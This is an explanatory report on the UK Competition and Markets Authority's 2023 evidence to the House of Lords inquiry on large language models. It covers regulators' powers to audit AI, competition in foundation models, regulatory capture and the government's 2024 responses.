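# The Competition and Markets Authority's evidence to the House of Lords inquiry on large language models

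## The inquiry and the regulator in 2023

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) is the UK's competition and consumer protection regulator, and its remit covers the whole economy. In October and November 2023 it gave evidence, first in writing and then in person, to a House of Lords inquiry into large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models learn statistical relationships between pieces of text and predict what should come next. They belong to a wider class called foundation models, which developers train on vast amounts of data and can then adapt to many tasks. One of the inquiry's concerns was whether the UK's existing regulators could cope with such systems.

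### The committee and its inquiry

The House of Lords is the unelected upper chamber of the UK Parliament. Its select committees are small cross-party groups of members who investigate a subject and publish recommendations. Baroness Stowell of Beeston chaired the thirteen-member Communications and Digital Committee, which covers the media, digital and creative industries.

A committee of this kind invites written submissions, questions witnesses in public and writes to ministers and public bodies. The government normally replies in writing to its report, and the House may debate it. The committee cannot change the law, give orders to a regulator or oblige ministers to accept a recommendation. Hansard's *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2024) records Lady Stowell moving that the House "takes note" of the report, a motion that does not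 commit the government to anything.

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee opened the inquiry on 7 July 2023. In its launch notice, *How will AI large language models shape the future*, the committee said it would look at what needed to happen over the next one to three years, and asked for written evidence by 5 September. It held hearings from September to late November. Before publishing its report, *Large language models and generative AI*, on 2 February 2024, the committee heard 41 expert witnesses, read over 900 pages of written evidence, met small and medium-sized businesses, and visited Google. Members chose language models as a fairly self-contained case study of generative AI, and took three years as their horizon.

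### The AI White Paper

The government had set out its own plans in March 2023, in DSIT's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), generally known as the AI White Paper. (DSIT is the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and a white paper is a statement of policy that may or may not lead to a law.) Ministers decided against immediate legislation. They also decided against a new AI regulator, which they thought would cause confusion and cut across the work of expert bodies. Instead they asked existing regulators to apply five principles, each within its own field:

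- Safety, security and robustness. AI systems should work securely and reliably throughout their lives, and those responsible should keep assessing the risks.
- Appropriate transparency and explainability. People should be able to find out how and when an organisation uses AI, and to understand its decisions to a degree that suits the risk.
- Fairness. Systems should not undermine legal rights, discriminate unfairly or create unfair market outcomes.
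- Accountability and governance. Someone should oversee each system effectively, with clear lines of responsibility.
- Contestability and redress. People should be able to challenge a harmful decision or outcome where appropriate.

The principles had no statutory force, and regulators had to apply them with their existing powers and resources. The government expected that it would later give regulators a legal duty to have "due regard" to the principles, unless monitoring showed that the duty was unnecessary.

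This left a great deal to the regulators. Katherine Holden of techUK, a technology trade association, put their number at more than 95, according to a UK Parliament transcript from October 2023. DSIT acknowledged that some had limited capacity and little access to AI expertise, and that some feared they lacked the legal basis even to consider the principles. The CMA supported the non-statutory start, but pointed out in *The Competition and Markets Authority's response to government's White Paper, 'AI regulation'* that regulators could not enforce the principles directly, because the White Paper put no new obligations on companies. Regulators could act only where a principle overlapped with a duty they already had. The CMA's own duties overlapped a lot with fairness but little with safety, which it saw only through the "narrow lenses" of harm to competition and to consumers.

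Whether the policy would work therefore depended on what each regulator could actually do, and the committee went and asked. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models* (2023), a list of the inquiry's papers, includes ten letters that Lady Stowell sent on 14 September 2023. They went to:

- the CMA
- Ofcom, the communications regulator
- the Information Commissioner's Office, for data protection
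- the Financial Conduct Authority
- the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers
- the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency
- the Equality and Human Rights Commission
- Ofqual, for examinations
- the Solicitors Regulation Authority
- the Advertising Standards Authority.

The CMA's reply, Hayter (2023), reproduces the ten questions it received. Will Hayter was a senior director of the Digital Markets Unit (DMU), the part of the CMA that runs its work on large digital firms. The committee asked how many AI governance staff and data scientists the regulator employed, which of its powers would help to deliver the five principles, and where those powers would fall short. It also asked about algorithm audits, which can examine the policies around an automated system (a governance audit), its inputs and outputs (an empirical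 audit), or its code and data (a technical audit). The Bank of England answered the same opening question about staff, which suggests that the committee sent all ten regulators much the same list.

### The CMA's powers and the bill before Parliament

In 2023 the CMA had four main tools. It could investigate a takeover, and block it or attach conditions if it threatened a substantial loss of competition. It could enforce competition law against anti-competitive agreements, such as cartels, and against abuse of a dominant market position. It could examine an entire market through a market study or a full investigation, and a full investigation could end in binding remedies even if no firm had broken the law. It could also enforce consumer law against unfair trading, though it then had to go to court to do so.

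These tools applied to AI as to anything else. The CMA already had consumer cases open against Amazon and Google over fake reviews, and one of its concerns was whether the companies' AI detection systems were robust enough. Ofcom had proposed that the CMA investigate the cloud computing market, where most developers of foundation models rent their computing power. But in a competition case the regulator has to show that a particular firm has already broken the law, and in a fast-moving market the firm's rivals may be gone by then.

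The government introduced the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers (DMCC) Bill in April 2023 to deal with this, and it became an Act in May 2024. Under the bill, the CMA could designate a firm as having strategic market status (SMS) in a digital activity linked to the UK. The firm needed substantial and entrenched market power in that activity, a position of strategic significance, and turnover above £25 billion worldwide or £1 billion in the UK.

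Hayter told the committee that designation could have three consequences. The CMA could set conduct requirements, which are rules fixed in advance for how the firm must behave. It could make a pro-competition intervention to remedy a competition problem it had found. The firm would also have to report certain mergers before completing them, whereas UK law otherwise let companies decide whether to report a deal. A separate part of the bill, on consumer law, would let the CMA fine firms without going to court.

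Designation covered a specific activity, not a company's whole business. An AI system would come under the new rules only if it served a designated activity, as the CMA had explained in its response to the White Paper. Any company without SMS, including a model developer, would stay under the ordinary law.

### The foundation models review

On 18 September 2023, four days after Lady Stowell's letter, the CMA published the results of a review of foundation models that it had begun in May as part of its response to the White Paper. The launch document, *AI Foundation Models* (2023), limited the review to competition and consumer protection, and left copyright, data protection, jobs and the risks of artificial general intelligence to others. Staff then gathered evidence from more than 70 developers, businesses, consumer groups, academics and others. The short version of the findings, also titled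 *AI Foundation Models* (2023), describes a range of good and bad outcomes for the market. The CMA called these outcomes "stylised" and did not claim that any would happen.

The analysis follows the value chain from computing power and data, through model development, to the products people use. To train a model, a developer needs computing power, data, technical expertise and capital. It may then refine the model for a particular purpose (fine-tuning). Other firms can put the finished model into their own products by adapting it with a partner, writing a plug-in or paying for access through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program use another. Google, Microsoft and Amazon operated at nearly every step, owning data centres, developing models and selling products that could incorporate them. Microsoft had also invested $13 billion in OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT,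 and supplied it with cloud computing.

Computing power was the clearest way for a few firms to gain control. Larger models, trained on more data with more computing power, tended to perform better, so the cost of competing kept rising. The CMA cited estimated computing costs of $4 million for Meta's LLaMA, which had 65 billion parameters (the adjustable values that encode what a model has learned), and $100 million for Megatron-Turing NLG, which had 530 billion parameters. Specialised chips were scarce and came mainly from Nvidia. Most developers had to rent capacity from cloud providers, some of which had their own models, and the CMA heard concerns that larger companies would be "first in line".

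Data could work in a similar way. Meta and Stability AI had pre-trained popular models on publicly available data alone. If developers ran out of it, they would need private data, which a company with a social media platform or a search engine already has and an independent developer has to buy. Artificial data might fill the gap, but the CMA heard that training on it could degrade a model irreversibly. The report covers expertise in less detail, noting that small developers without skilled researchers and the money to pay them would be at a disadvantage. A large firm might also extend an early lead, since it can spread its costs over more customers and learn from more user feedback. In the worst case, a handful of firms would hold the leading models, keep them closed and impose unfair prices and terms.

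There was also evidence of competition. Developers had released around 160 foundation models. Some were open-source models, which the committee later called open access. Their trained parameters are available to others, whereas outsiders can reach a closed model only through its developer's service. After LLaMA leaked online in March 2023, an academic team used it to build a model called Alpaca for $600. Another group built Vicuna and estimated that it reached more than 90% of the quality of ChatGPT, though it called its test "non-scientific". These examples show that adapting a model had become cheap. They are weaker evidence that entering the market was cheap, because both teams relied on pre-training that Meta had paid for, and the CMA was unsure whether companies would keep releasing models openly.

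The CMA was also concerned that companies with power over models could extend it to the products built on them. A company that both supplies a model and competes in a market that uses it may have reason to refuse its rivals access, or to offer them worse terms. It could also bundle its AI features with software that customers already depend on. Microsoft, for example, was testing an assistant that worked across its email, office, search and cloud products. Such an assistant becomes more useful as it learns a customer's habits, but a customer who moves to a competitor loses that benefit unless the data can move too. Competition between model developers would reduce these risks but not remove them. The CMA could not tell whether foundation models would strengthen Google's position in online search or help chatbots to displace it. Businesses reported that, for the time being, they found it relatively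 easy to switch between ways of using the models.

The most immediate problem for consumers was false information. Models "hallucinate", producing convincing but incorrect answers, and the CMA heard that developers were unlikely ever to eliminate this. People could act on a wrong answer without realising it came from a machine, and then struggle to work out whether the developer or the seller was responsible. The technology could also make fake reviews, phishing emails and deepfakes cheaper to produce or more convincing. The CMA knew of no provider that let advertising shape its model's answers, but thought hidden advertising of this kind could appear in future and might break consumer law.

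### The seven proposed principles

The CMA did not ask for new AI rules in response. It saw vigorous competition in some parts of the market and warned that burdensome regulation could itself become a barrier to entry. It proposed seven principles for companies, summarised in its press release *Proposed principles to guide competitive AI markets and protect consumers*. These are separate from the White Paper's five principles, which the government had addressed to regulators. The law firm Cooley's *UK Antitrust Regulator Outlines Guiding Principles for AI Foundation Model Market* (2023) matched the CMA's principles to stages of the value chain. Access and diversity apply to the development of models, choice, flexibility and fair dealing to their use in other markets, transparency to their use by consumers, and accountability to every stage.

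1. Accountability: developers, and the firms that deploy their models, answer for the outputs that consumers receive.
2. Access: developers can keep obtaining the inputs they need, such as data and computing power, without unnecessary restrictions.
3. Diversity: the market sustains a mix of business models, including both open access and closed models.
4. Choice: businesses have enough options in how they use foundation models, from building one in-house to working with a partner.
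5. Flexibility: customers can switch between models or use several at once. This is easier if systems work together and people can take their data with them.
6. Fair dealing: firms do not behave anti-competitively, for instance by favouring their own products (self-preferencing) or by making customers take one product in order to get another (tying).
7. Transparency: consumers and businesses get enough information about the risks and limits of AI-generated content to make informed choices.

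The principles were not binding, and a company that ignored one would face action only if it had also broken existing competition or consumer law. Existing law covered some principles much more fully than others. Fair dealing largely restated what competition law already required of powerful firms, but nothing in the CMA's remit obliged a developer to release an open access model for the sake of diversity. Companies still had some reason to pay attention to the principles, because the CMA said they would inform its approach to AI, including its use of any new powers under the DMCC Bill. It consulted on a draft of the list in the UK, the US and elsewhere before confirming a final version in April 2024.

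## What the CMA told the committee, October and November 2023

The CMA answered Lady Stowell's ten questions in a letter from Will Hayter on 9 October 2023. The committee published the letter on 15 November, along with the other regulators' replies, and questioned a CMA witness on 21 November. The letter contains most of the detail, including a plain account of what the CMA could not do.

### Staff and past audits

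Hayter replied that the CMA had no staff dedicated to AI governance, which Hayter took to mean dealing with AI-related harms to competition and consumers. The CMA usually put together a team of lawyers, economists, policy staff and technologists for each project, then moved them to other work when it ended. Between 15 and 20 people had contributed to the foundation models review, equivalent to about ten people working full time for four months. Over the previous few years, six staff had also worked on AI policy, and a panel of nine outside experts advised the CMA on digital markets.

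Its technical staff were:

- nine data scientists, with funding approved for five more
- three data engineers, with funding approved for three more
- 20 technologists, who did research, gave policy advice and followed new developments.

Besides examining companies' AI, the nine data scientists analysed large datasets for the CMA's investigations and built tools for its own use, such as software that extracts information from documents. Hayter thought their number might change as the CMA prepared for its new duties under the DMCC Bill, but gave no target. A staffing table that the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee later published lists "3 further AI specialists" among the CMA's plans, but Hayter's letter does not mention them.

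The three types of audit that the committee asked about came from *Auditing algorithms* (2022), a discussion paper from the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). The CMA, Ofcom, the Information Commissioner's Office and the Financial Conduct Authority coordinate their work through the forum. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin quotes the paper's example of a platform that has to control hate speech. In a governance audit, auditors might read the platform's definition of hate speech and check whether people review the system's decisions. In an empirical audit, they might set up simulated users and record what the platform shows them.

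The CMA had not audited any language models in the previous five years. This is weak evidence about its ability to do so, since ChatGPT was less than a year old. Hayter counted around ten investigations of other large systems, which he compared to governance and empirical audits but not to technical audits. Some were public, while a minority were internal exercises that led to no formal action.

Hayter said the CMA might need to audit a language model during a market study or an enforcement case, or to check that a company was keeping to a remedy. In almost every case it would request information that amounted to a governance audit. It was also prepared to carry out empirical and technical audits, and he described it as "well-equipped" to do so. For White Paper principles such as transparency and accountability, he expected the CMA to look at a company's policies, disclosures and terms as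 well as the model.

Hayter expected familiar competition and consumer problems to spread faster and across more markets with language models, but he did not expect many new kinds of problem. He drew on CMA research from 2021 into the harms algorithms can cause. For example, personalised offers can target vulnerable people and are hard for anyone else to detect, and a platform can use an algorithm to favour its own products. Companies sometimes cause such harms unintentionally. If a company does not know what its system is doing, its policies and internal messages will not reveal it, so someone has to test the system.

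### The gap in testing powers

Hayter called it "critical" for the CMA to be able to "interrogate AI in its working context", which means examining what a system does when it is running. He said this would allow the CMA to detect a breach of the law and gather evidence of it, design a remedy that fitted the problem, and monitor whether the remedy was working.

In October 2023 the CMA could do little of this, because none of its existing powers let it test a company's algorithms. For example, Hayter said, it could not require a business to enter particular prompts into its AI system and hand over the outputs.

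CMA staff could still type questions into a public chatbot. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body that studies data and AI, describes six methods of inspecting online platforms, several of which need little help from the company, such as surveying users, automatically collecting material from public pages (scraping), and creating simulated users. But these outside tests capture only what a product does for those users at that time. They do not cover systems a company runs internally or versions it has since replaced, and they may miss what the product shows a real customer with years of purchase history.

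The DMCC Bill would fill part of the gap by allowing the CMA to observe the systems of firms with SMS and, where appropriate, test them. Hayter welcomed this, but pointed out that the new tools would not extend beyond the digital markets regime to ordinary competition and consumer enforcement. The CMA would therefore have no power to test the systems of a company without SMS, and it could not use the new tools in an ordinary competition case against a company with SMS. This limit remained after the bill passed. In its *Refining our Competition Regime Consultation* response of 2026, the CMA was still supporting a proposal to extend its testing powers to those cases.

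Hayter did not expect the CMA to do much of the testing, even for designated firms. Its role would "likely focus" on reviewing a firm's own plans for checking how its language models behaved, and those plans might include any of the three types of audit. This would save the CMA a lot of work, but the firm would design most of the tests, and the CMA would need enough expertise to spot poor ones. The CMA's power to run its own test would still matter as a threat, since a firm would know that the CMA could check its results.

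The letter also covers practical problems that the bill would not solve. Companies did not always give the CMA enough information about their AI systems, such as a detailed description of the training data. API access could be hard to obtain, especially if the company had built the API only for internal use. Without that access, investigators may have to enter questions by hand when they need thousands of answers. The CMA also had to compete with private companies for people skilled in AI, machine learning and engineering.

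### A hypothetical case

Suppose a large company owns an online shop and runs an AI assistant that recommends products. Other retailers complain that the assistant sends people to the company's shop even when the same product is cheaper elsewhere.

Under ordinary competition law, the CMA would have to show that the company held a dominant position and had abused it. It could ask for the company's policy on recommendations, documents about the assistant's design and the results of any tests it had already run. Staff could also pose as shoppers and record the answers. If they found that the assistant recommended the company's shop unusually often, the company could reply that the assistant favours retailers with fast delivery and that its own shop delivers fastest.

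The company could settle this with a controlled test. It would run the same shopping questions many times on a copy of the assistant, changing only which shop appears to belong to the company. If the recommendations changed while price, delivery time and customer ratings stayed the same, delivery could not explain the difference. CMA staff could not run this test from outside, because they could not change the information that the assistant holds about each shop, and the CMA had no power to make the company run it. The CMA might therefore have a suspicious pattern and an explanation that it could not rule out. A consumer law case, perhaps over a claim that the recommendations were impartial, would face the same problem.

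Under the proposed regime, the CMA would first designate the company as having SMS in a digital activity that included the assistant. If the designation covered only the company's search engine and not the assistant, the new powers would not help. If it did cover the assistant, the CMA could set a conduct requirement that barred the company from favouring its own products, and would then have to show a breach of that requirement instead of an abuse of dominance. The CMA could run the controlled test on the company's system, but on Hayter's account it would more probably begin by asking whether the company's own plans for detecting favouritism included a test as good as this one.

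A smaller company whose assistant did the same thing would stay under ordinary law, and the CMA could not require the test. This makes some sense, since a small company can do less damage to competition. The argument works less well for consumer law, because a misleading recommendation harms the person who relies on it whatever the company's size.

### The hearing of 21 November

Hayley Fletcher, the CMA director who had led the foundation models review, appeared before the committee on 21 November alongside witnesses from Ofcom, the Information Commissioner's Office and the Equality and Human Rights Commission. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) records the chair, Lady Stowell, thanking her for standing in at short notice. Four days earlier, OpenAI's board had dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and Microsoft had since offered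 to hire him.

The Bishop of Leeds, a member of the committee, asked what problems the regulators expected over the next three years and whether the existing framework could handle them. Fletcher said it was very difficult to predict what would happen. As in its review, the CMA considered a range of outcomes, from strong competition to weak, and had proposed its seven principles to guide the market towards stronger competition.

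The bishop was not satisfied and, referring to the events at OpenAI, asked how, "beyond wishful thinking", the CMA would stop large technology companies from concentrating power and driving out their challengers. Fletcher declined to discuss OpenAI because the facts were not yet clear. She returned to the principles, singling out fair dealing and access to inputs. She believed the CMA could use these to prevent concentration "concretely".

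This was the weakest part of Fletcher's evidence, because the principles were not binding and a market can become concentrated without anyone breaking the law, for example if one company can afford more chips than its rivals. She did not mention the stronger tools for such cases, including merger control, market investigations and the bill's conduct requirements, although Hayter had listed them in his letter.

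Baroness Harding then asked where in the value chain regulators could have the most effect, and how far along it their powers extended. Fletcher answered that the CMA considered the whole chain, because how developers build models affects the choices businesses and consumers have later. She said the CMA's competition and consumer powers allowed this, and that it had already taken this approach in the foundation models review. The review shows that the CMA could study every stage, but studying a market takes much less evidence than proving a case against a company.

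Her claim has better support on the law itself. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, the CMA said in its response to the White Paper that, within its remit, it already held companies responsible for the effects of the AI systems they deployed. The CMA acknowledged some harder cases, such as a hypothetical one in which several algorithms learn to collude without any human intending it. Ofcom's position was narrower. Its witness, Yih-Choung Teh, told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee that Ofcom concentrated on the services people use and would influence model developers mainly through those services.

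Lady Harding also asked who would be liable when something went wrong. She had first asked Ofcom about an app for children that relies on another company's language model, then put the broader question to the other witnesses. Fletcher said the answer depended on the circumstances. One business might use a model off the shelf, while another might fine-tune it with its own data and expertise for its own customers. She said everyone involved had a part in making clear who was accountable, but called liability "a complex and open question" on which the CMA was seeking views. Its proposed accountability principle covered both developers and deployers, but the CMA had not yet worked out how to divide responsibility between them.

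Baroness Healy asked whether the regulators had enough technical staff, and whether an agreed standard for auditing language models would help. Fletcher was more optimistic about staffing than Hayter had been. She agreed that specialists were hard to attract and keep, but said that the CMA had "significant internal capability" and that people came because their work had a visible effect. She added that the CMA was used to competing with private employers for economists and lawyers.

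On audits, she said that the DRCF was already examining what third parties could contribute. The DRCF's *Building capabilities to assess algorithmic systems* (2023), published that September, had announced future work on the growing market for third-party audits. Fletcher thought that standards would be important, but did not suggest who should write them. In any particular case, the CMA would also have to consider the company's behaviour, its internal policies and how the model worked. An outside auditor's certificate would therefore not be enough to clear a company, because a model could pass every test of accuracy while its owner unlawfully forced customers to buy it with another product.

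### The chair's challenge

Before the questions about staff, Lady Stowell, the chair, had raised what looked to her like an inconsistency. The CMA's letter suggested that it had "quite limited ability to interrogate AI", particularly in tests on algorithms, but Fletcher's first answers had made it sound "on top of it all". Lady Stowell asked Fletcher whether the limits were real and offered her the chance to reply in writing later.

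Fletcher said she had meant that competition law applied across the value chain and that every firm had to comply with consumer law. She added that language models were complex and the CMA needed the right information to understand them. There were "some limitations to that", but the CMA so far believed it had the tools it needed. She offered to clarify the point.

The first half of this reply is consistent with the letter. Fletcher was describing where the law applies, while Hayter had described the CMA's power to collect evidence. A law can apply to a company even if the regulator has no good way of finding out whether the company has broken it, and Hayter did not suggest in his letter that any part of the value chain lay outside competition or consumer law.

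Fletcher's remark about having the right tools is harder to reconcile with Hayter's letter, which named a specific power that the CMA lacked and warned that the gap could hamper enforcement in AI-related cases. Both statements can be true if Fletcher meant that the CMA had so far managed to learn what it needed about the market. It had never audited a language model, so it may not yet have encountered the problem in practice. But she did not say this, and the chair had asked specifically about tests. The letter is more reliable on this point because the CMA had several weeks to prepare it and Fletcher did not withdraw anything in it.

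In the letter, Hayter had called the CMA well-equipped to carry out empirical and technical audits, but explained two pages later that it could not conduct tests on a company's algorithms. This probably means that the CMA had staff who knew how to do such an audit, but would depend on the company's cooperation for much of the access.

The papers published by the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee contain no later clarification from the CMA. The committee's list of correspondence includes the CMA's October letter but nothing later from the CMA. Its report lists one written submission from the CMA, LLM0100. This is almost certainly the October letter again, because its number falls in an unbroken run, LLM0098 to LLM0107, from the same ten regulators Lady Stowell had written to in September.

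## The committee's report and the government's replies, 2024

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee published its report on 2 February 2024, ten weeks after questioning the CMA. Members supported the White Paper's reliance on existing regulators and thought it too early for an extensive new law on language models. But they warned that concentrated market power and regulatory capture needed "urgent attention", and that ministers were too slow to give regulators the tools they needed.

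The government published its response on 2 May, with a covering letter from Michelle Donelan, the Conservative Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology. Lady Stowell wrote back the same day, and Donelan answered on 16 May. According to Stowell (2024), the government had at first told the media that it did "not accept" the findings, but its formal response showed more common ground. Labour won the general election in July, and a Labour minister, Lord Vallance, replied when the Lords debated the report on 21 November.

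### Open and closed models

The committee could not predict how competitive the market would be. It thought a few of the largest models might power many smaller ones, much as a few companies already dominated other digital markets. It also saw a contest between developers of closed and open access models, each wanting rules that suited them. Strict limits on releasing a model's parameters would hurt open developers and leave closed developers with fewer rivals, while an exemption for open models would do the opposite.

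The committee associated closed models with the most advanced capabilities and with a few laboratories: OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Open access models were cheaper, and other businesses could examine and adapt them, but they did worse on broad tests of ability, and developers had fewer ways to recall one that proved harmful. Microsoft and Google, which both had a commercial interest in closed models, said they generally supported open access technology but wanted more safeguards on powerful open models.

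Ben Brooks of Stability AI, which develops open access models, argued that governments had done too little to protect digital competition, resulting in "one search engine, two social media platforms and three cloud computing providers". He asked the government to make "open innovation and competition in AI" an explicit policy objective. His company stood to gain from such a policy, and his count was more rhetorical than exact, but the CMA had also found that Google, Microsoft and Amazon were present at nearly every step of the value chain.

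Neil Lawrence, the DeepMind Professor of Machine Learning at the University of Cambridge, compared AI with the early internet, when open-source software helped Google compete with Microsoft. He thought large technology companies now wanted closed systems "because they do not want to be disrupted". The comparison fits companies that use models better than those that build them, because pre-training is expensive. The research group Epoch told the committee that developing a leading model could cost between $600 million and $3 billion within three years.

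Using models mattered more to the UK than building them. The country had about 3,170 AI companies, 88% of them small or very small, and the committee expected only a few to build language models. It concluded that the UK would benefit most from a mixture of open and closed technology. It therefore took up only part of Brooks's proposal, asking the government to make market competition an explicit objective but not to favour open models over closed ones. It also asked ministers to work with the CMA to keep competition in foundation models "under close review".

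Another of the committee's recommendations, mandatory safety tests for high-risk models, could work against this. The tests would be backed by powers to suspend a release or order websites to take a model down, and could be a heavy burden for a small open developer. The committee said they must not create undue barriers to the market, particularly for open access providers. It left the details to the AI Safety Institute, the government's new body for testing advanced models, working with industry, regulators and civil society.

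In the government's response, Donelan (2024) agreed that open-source AI would help competition and promised to keep working closely with the CMA. This accepted the substance of the request for a review but set no timetable and made no commitment to report. On the explicit objective, she wrote that a competitive market enabled innovation and pointed to the powers the CMA would gain from the DMCC Bill.

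Those powers could not replace the objective. The bill would let the CMA act against companies that already had entrenched market power, but the committee also wanted to stop the government's AI policies from entrenching companies' market power. In her letter of 2 May, Lady Stowell asked ministers to build competition into the design and review of new policies and standards, and to have critics inside and outside government test the results.

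Donelan (2024) replied on 16 May that competition and innovation were already among the core objectives of the government's Plan for Digital Regulation, which covered digital markets in general. She added that, before legislating on AI, the government would need to consider whether new measures would unduly dampen competition or innovation. This came close to what the committee wanted but applied only to legislation, while much of the UK's AI policy consisted of guidance and voluntary standards.

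Lady Stowell repeated the request in the November debate. She feared that companies with powerful foundation models could "throttle" the smaller firms building products on them, and asked the new government to confirm that it would deter bad behaviour by large technology companies, "not defer to it". Hansard records that Lord Vallance agreed that innovation needed "fair and open competition" and said the measures in the DMCC Act would begin by January 2025. He did not adopt the objective or answer her question about deference. Both governments supported competition in general and left the CMA to protect it.

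### Regulatory capture

The committee thought companies could gain undue influence over regulation by lobbying for favourable rules. They could also gain it if officials who lacked technical knowledge relied on a small group of industry experts, or if officials and experts shared assumptions so completely that nobody challenged them. The resulting rules could protect established companies, for example by making it harder for competitors to enter the market.

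Several of the witnesses who warned of this had commercial reasons to do so. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in start-ups and so has an interest in light regulation as well as open markets, said that large AI businesses must not be allowed to form a "government-protected cartel" on the strength of "speculative claims of AI risk". OpenUK, which promotes open technology, and the technology company Nquiring Minds also raised concerns. Commercial motives were less obvious for Lawrence, who saw "a very serious danger of regulatory capture", and for the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies and feared that large companies would use remote risks to distract policymakers.

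The committee also pointed to industry groups on both sides. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic led the Frontier Model Forum, while Meta and IBM backed the AI Alliance, which promoted open science. Large technology companies were reportedly paying the salaries of some US congressional staff who worked on AI. This evidence, some of it American, concerned companies' opportunity and motive to influence regulation. The committee called the risk of capture "real and growing", but its chapter on the subject does not identify any UK rule that companies had already influenced in their favour.

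It still wanted stronger safeguards in DSIT and the regulators, which would include the CMA. Its suggestions were:

- measuring how new policies and standards affect competition
- "red teaming", in which people deliberately argue against a proposal to expose its weaknesses, along with other internal and external challenge
- more technical training for officials
- publishing proposed technical standards and benchmarks for consultation.

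Donelan offered none of these in her response. She agreed on the need to guard against conflicts of interest, and said that people joining the AI Safety Institute's research unit had to declare theirs. Lady Stowell was "disappointed" and wrote that safeguards needed to go beyond declarations, because officials' growing reliance on outside expertise could unintentionally favour established companies.

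In her second reply, Donelan said that the government had brought technical experts in-house "without compromising our impartiality". The AI Safety Institute had hired people with experience at leading AI companies, and it would not decide regulation. In-house experts make a government less dependent on companies for advice, but they do less to prevent groupthink, since people who have worked at the same few companies may share the same assumptions. Neither of Donelan's replies covered safeguards in regulators such as the CMA.

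Three committee members raised regulatory capture again in the November debate. Lady Stowell warned that government would constantly be catching up with the technology and need help from business. Baroness Wheatcroft listed avoiding capture among the committee's most important recommendations, and Lord Kamall warned that large companies might lobby for rules that imposed costs on their competitors. Lord Vallance did not mention the subject, so the new government, like its predecessor, did not respond to the proposed safeguards.

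### Ian Hogarth's investments

The committee used Ian Hogarth's appointment to illustrate the need for more openness. In June 2023, DSIT had chosen Hogarth, a technology entrepreneur, to lead the taskforce that later became the AI Safety Institute. He and his investment platform had invested in businesses directly associated with the taskforce's work. DSIT said at the time that he had agreed to measures including selling his personal holdings in companies that built foundation models or safety tools for them.

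Lady Stowell asked for details in September 2023. Sarah Munby, DSIT's permanent secretary and most senior civil servant, replied on 19 October that she had reviewed Hogarth's direct and indirect holdings and signed a joint statement with him. She would not publish the statement because it was commercially sensitive. Munby wrote that she and Hogarth "are putting in place" suitable measures for each holding, so some were not yet complete.

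The committee wrote that there was "no suggestion of a link" between Hogarth's investments, his appointment and the government's later policy shift towards AI safety during 2023. Members questioned him in public and met Munby in private. They praised his commitment to public service, acknowledged that it had cost him money, and said they were reassured by how seriously the government treated conflicts of interest.

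The committee objected that the public could not check what had been done, because DSIT had set no deadline for confirming that the measures were complete and had published too little about them. It recommended that, for high-profile AI roles, the government should describe the types of measures planned and confirm publicly within six months of the appointment that they were complete. Donelan's response described the institute's internal procedure but addressed neither point.

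After the change of government, DSIT (2024) launched a collection of registers of interests on 14 October and added Hogarth's four days later, sixteen months after his appointment. The inquiry's published correspondence ends with the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Letter from the Chair to Sarah Munby, Permanent Secretary* (2024), dated 29 October. In the November debate, Lady Stowell welcomed the publication of senior figures' interests as "a really good example to everyone else".

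DSIT's register, *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*, lists four investments that fell directly within the taskforce's scope: Anthropic, Conjecture, Lakera and Stability AI. Hogarth sold his shares in the first three and arranged to receive no personal gain from Stability AI. He also sold his investment in Faculty, although it was outside the taskforce's scope. The sale prices reflected the assets' value in June 2023, so he could not profit from anything that happened after he took the job. He agreed to stay out of procurement decisions involving companies in which he had a financial interest, and to keep non-public information from his outside interests.

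This was most of what the committee had wanted to know about Hogarth, but the register gives no dates for the sales, so it does not show whether he completed them within six months. Neither government committed in these exchanges to a six-month deadline for future appointments.

### Staff and powers

The committee used the ten regulators' letters to compare their specialist staff, counted as full-time equivalents. The main figures were:

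| Regulator | Specialist staff | Plans |
|---|---|---|
| Ofcom | 60 data scientists and machine learning experts | Recruiting |
| Information Commissioner's Office | 9 AI governance staff, with more on related issues | Under review |
| Equality and Human Rights Commission | No AI governance specialists or data scientists | Wants data scientists but has limited funding |
| CMA | 9 data scientists, 3 data engineers, 20 technologists | 3 AI specialists, 5 data scientists, 3 data engineers |
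| Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency | 1.5 AI governance specialists, 2 data scientists | 3 AI specialists, 14 digital and technology roles |
| Ofqual | No AI governance specialists, but some data experts | Under review |
| Bank of England and Prudential Regulation Authority | 1.5 AI regulation staff, 82 data scientists | None |
| Financial Conduct Authority | More than 75 data scientists, 3 AI Lab staff | None |
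| Solicitors Regulation Authority | 3 data scientists | Under review |
| Advertising Standards Authority | 5 data scientists | 2 data scientists in 2024 |

The committee called the table "indicative", and its figures are hard to compare. Most of the Bank of England's data scientists, for example, worked on monetary policy or in the Prudential Regulation Authority. The CMA's entry largely matches Will Hayter's letter, apart from the figure of three AI specialists. The next entry, for the medicines regulator, also lists three, so the CMA's figure may be a copying error.

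Hayter's main concern is harder to find in the report. The committee wrote that regulators repeatedly described gaps in their powers to gather information from developers and "interrogate AI in its working context". Hayter had used the same phrase, but the footnote cites the Solicitors Regulation Authority. The passage names several regulators and discusses their strengths and weaknesses, but does not mention the CMA or Hayter's example about prompts.

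The recommendation nevertheless addressed the problem he had described. The committee asked the government to give the main AI regulators standard powers to gather information and carry out governance, empirical and technical audits. It also wanted "meaningful sanctions" for the worst conduct, because regulators' penalties varied so much that the same problem might be punished differently depending on the sector. The audit powers could have gone further for the CMA than the DMCC Bill, which allowed tests only on firms with SMS. However, the committee did not say which regulators were the main ones or what the penalties should be.

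New powers would also be of little use without staff to exercise them. The White Paper had promised central teams to support and coordinate regulators, but in November 2023 witnesses from Ofcom and the Information Commissioner's Office did not seem to know what was happening with the teams. DSIT told the committee that the teams had 23 staff. The committee called progress "inadequate" and asked for an update on staffing and policy.

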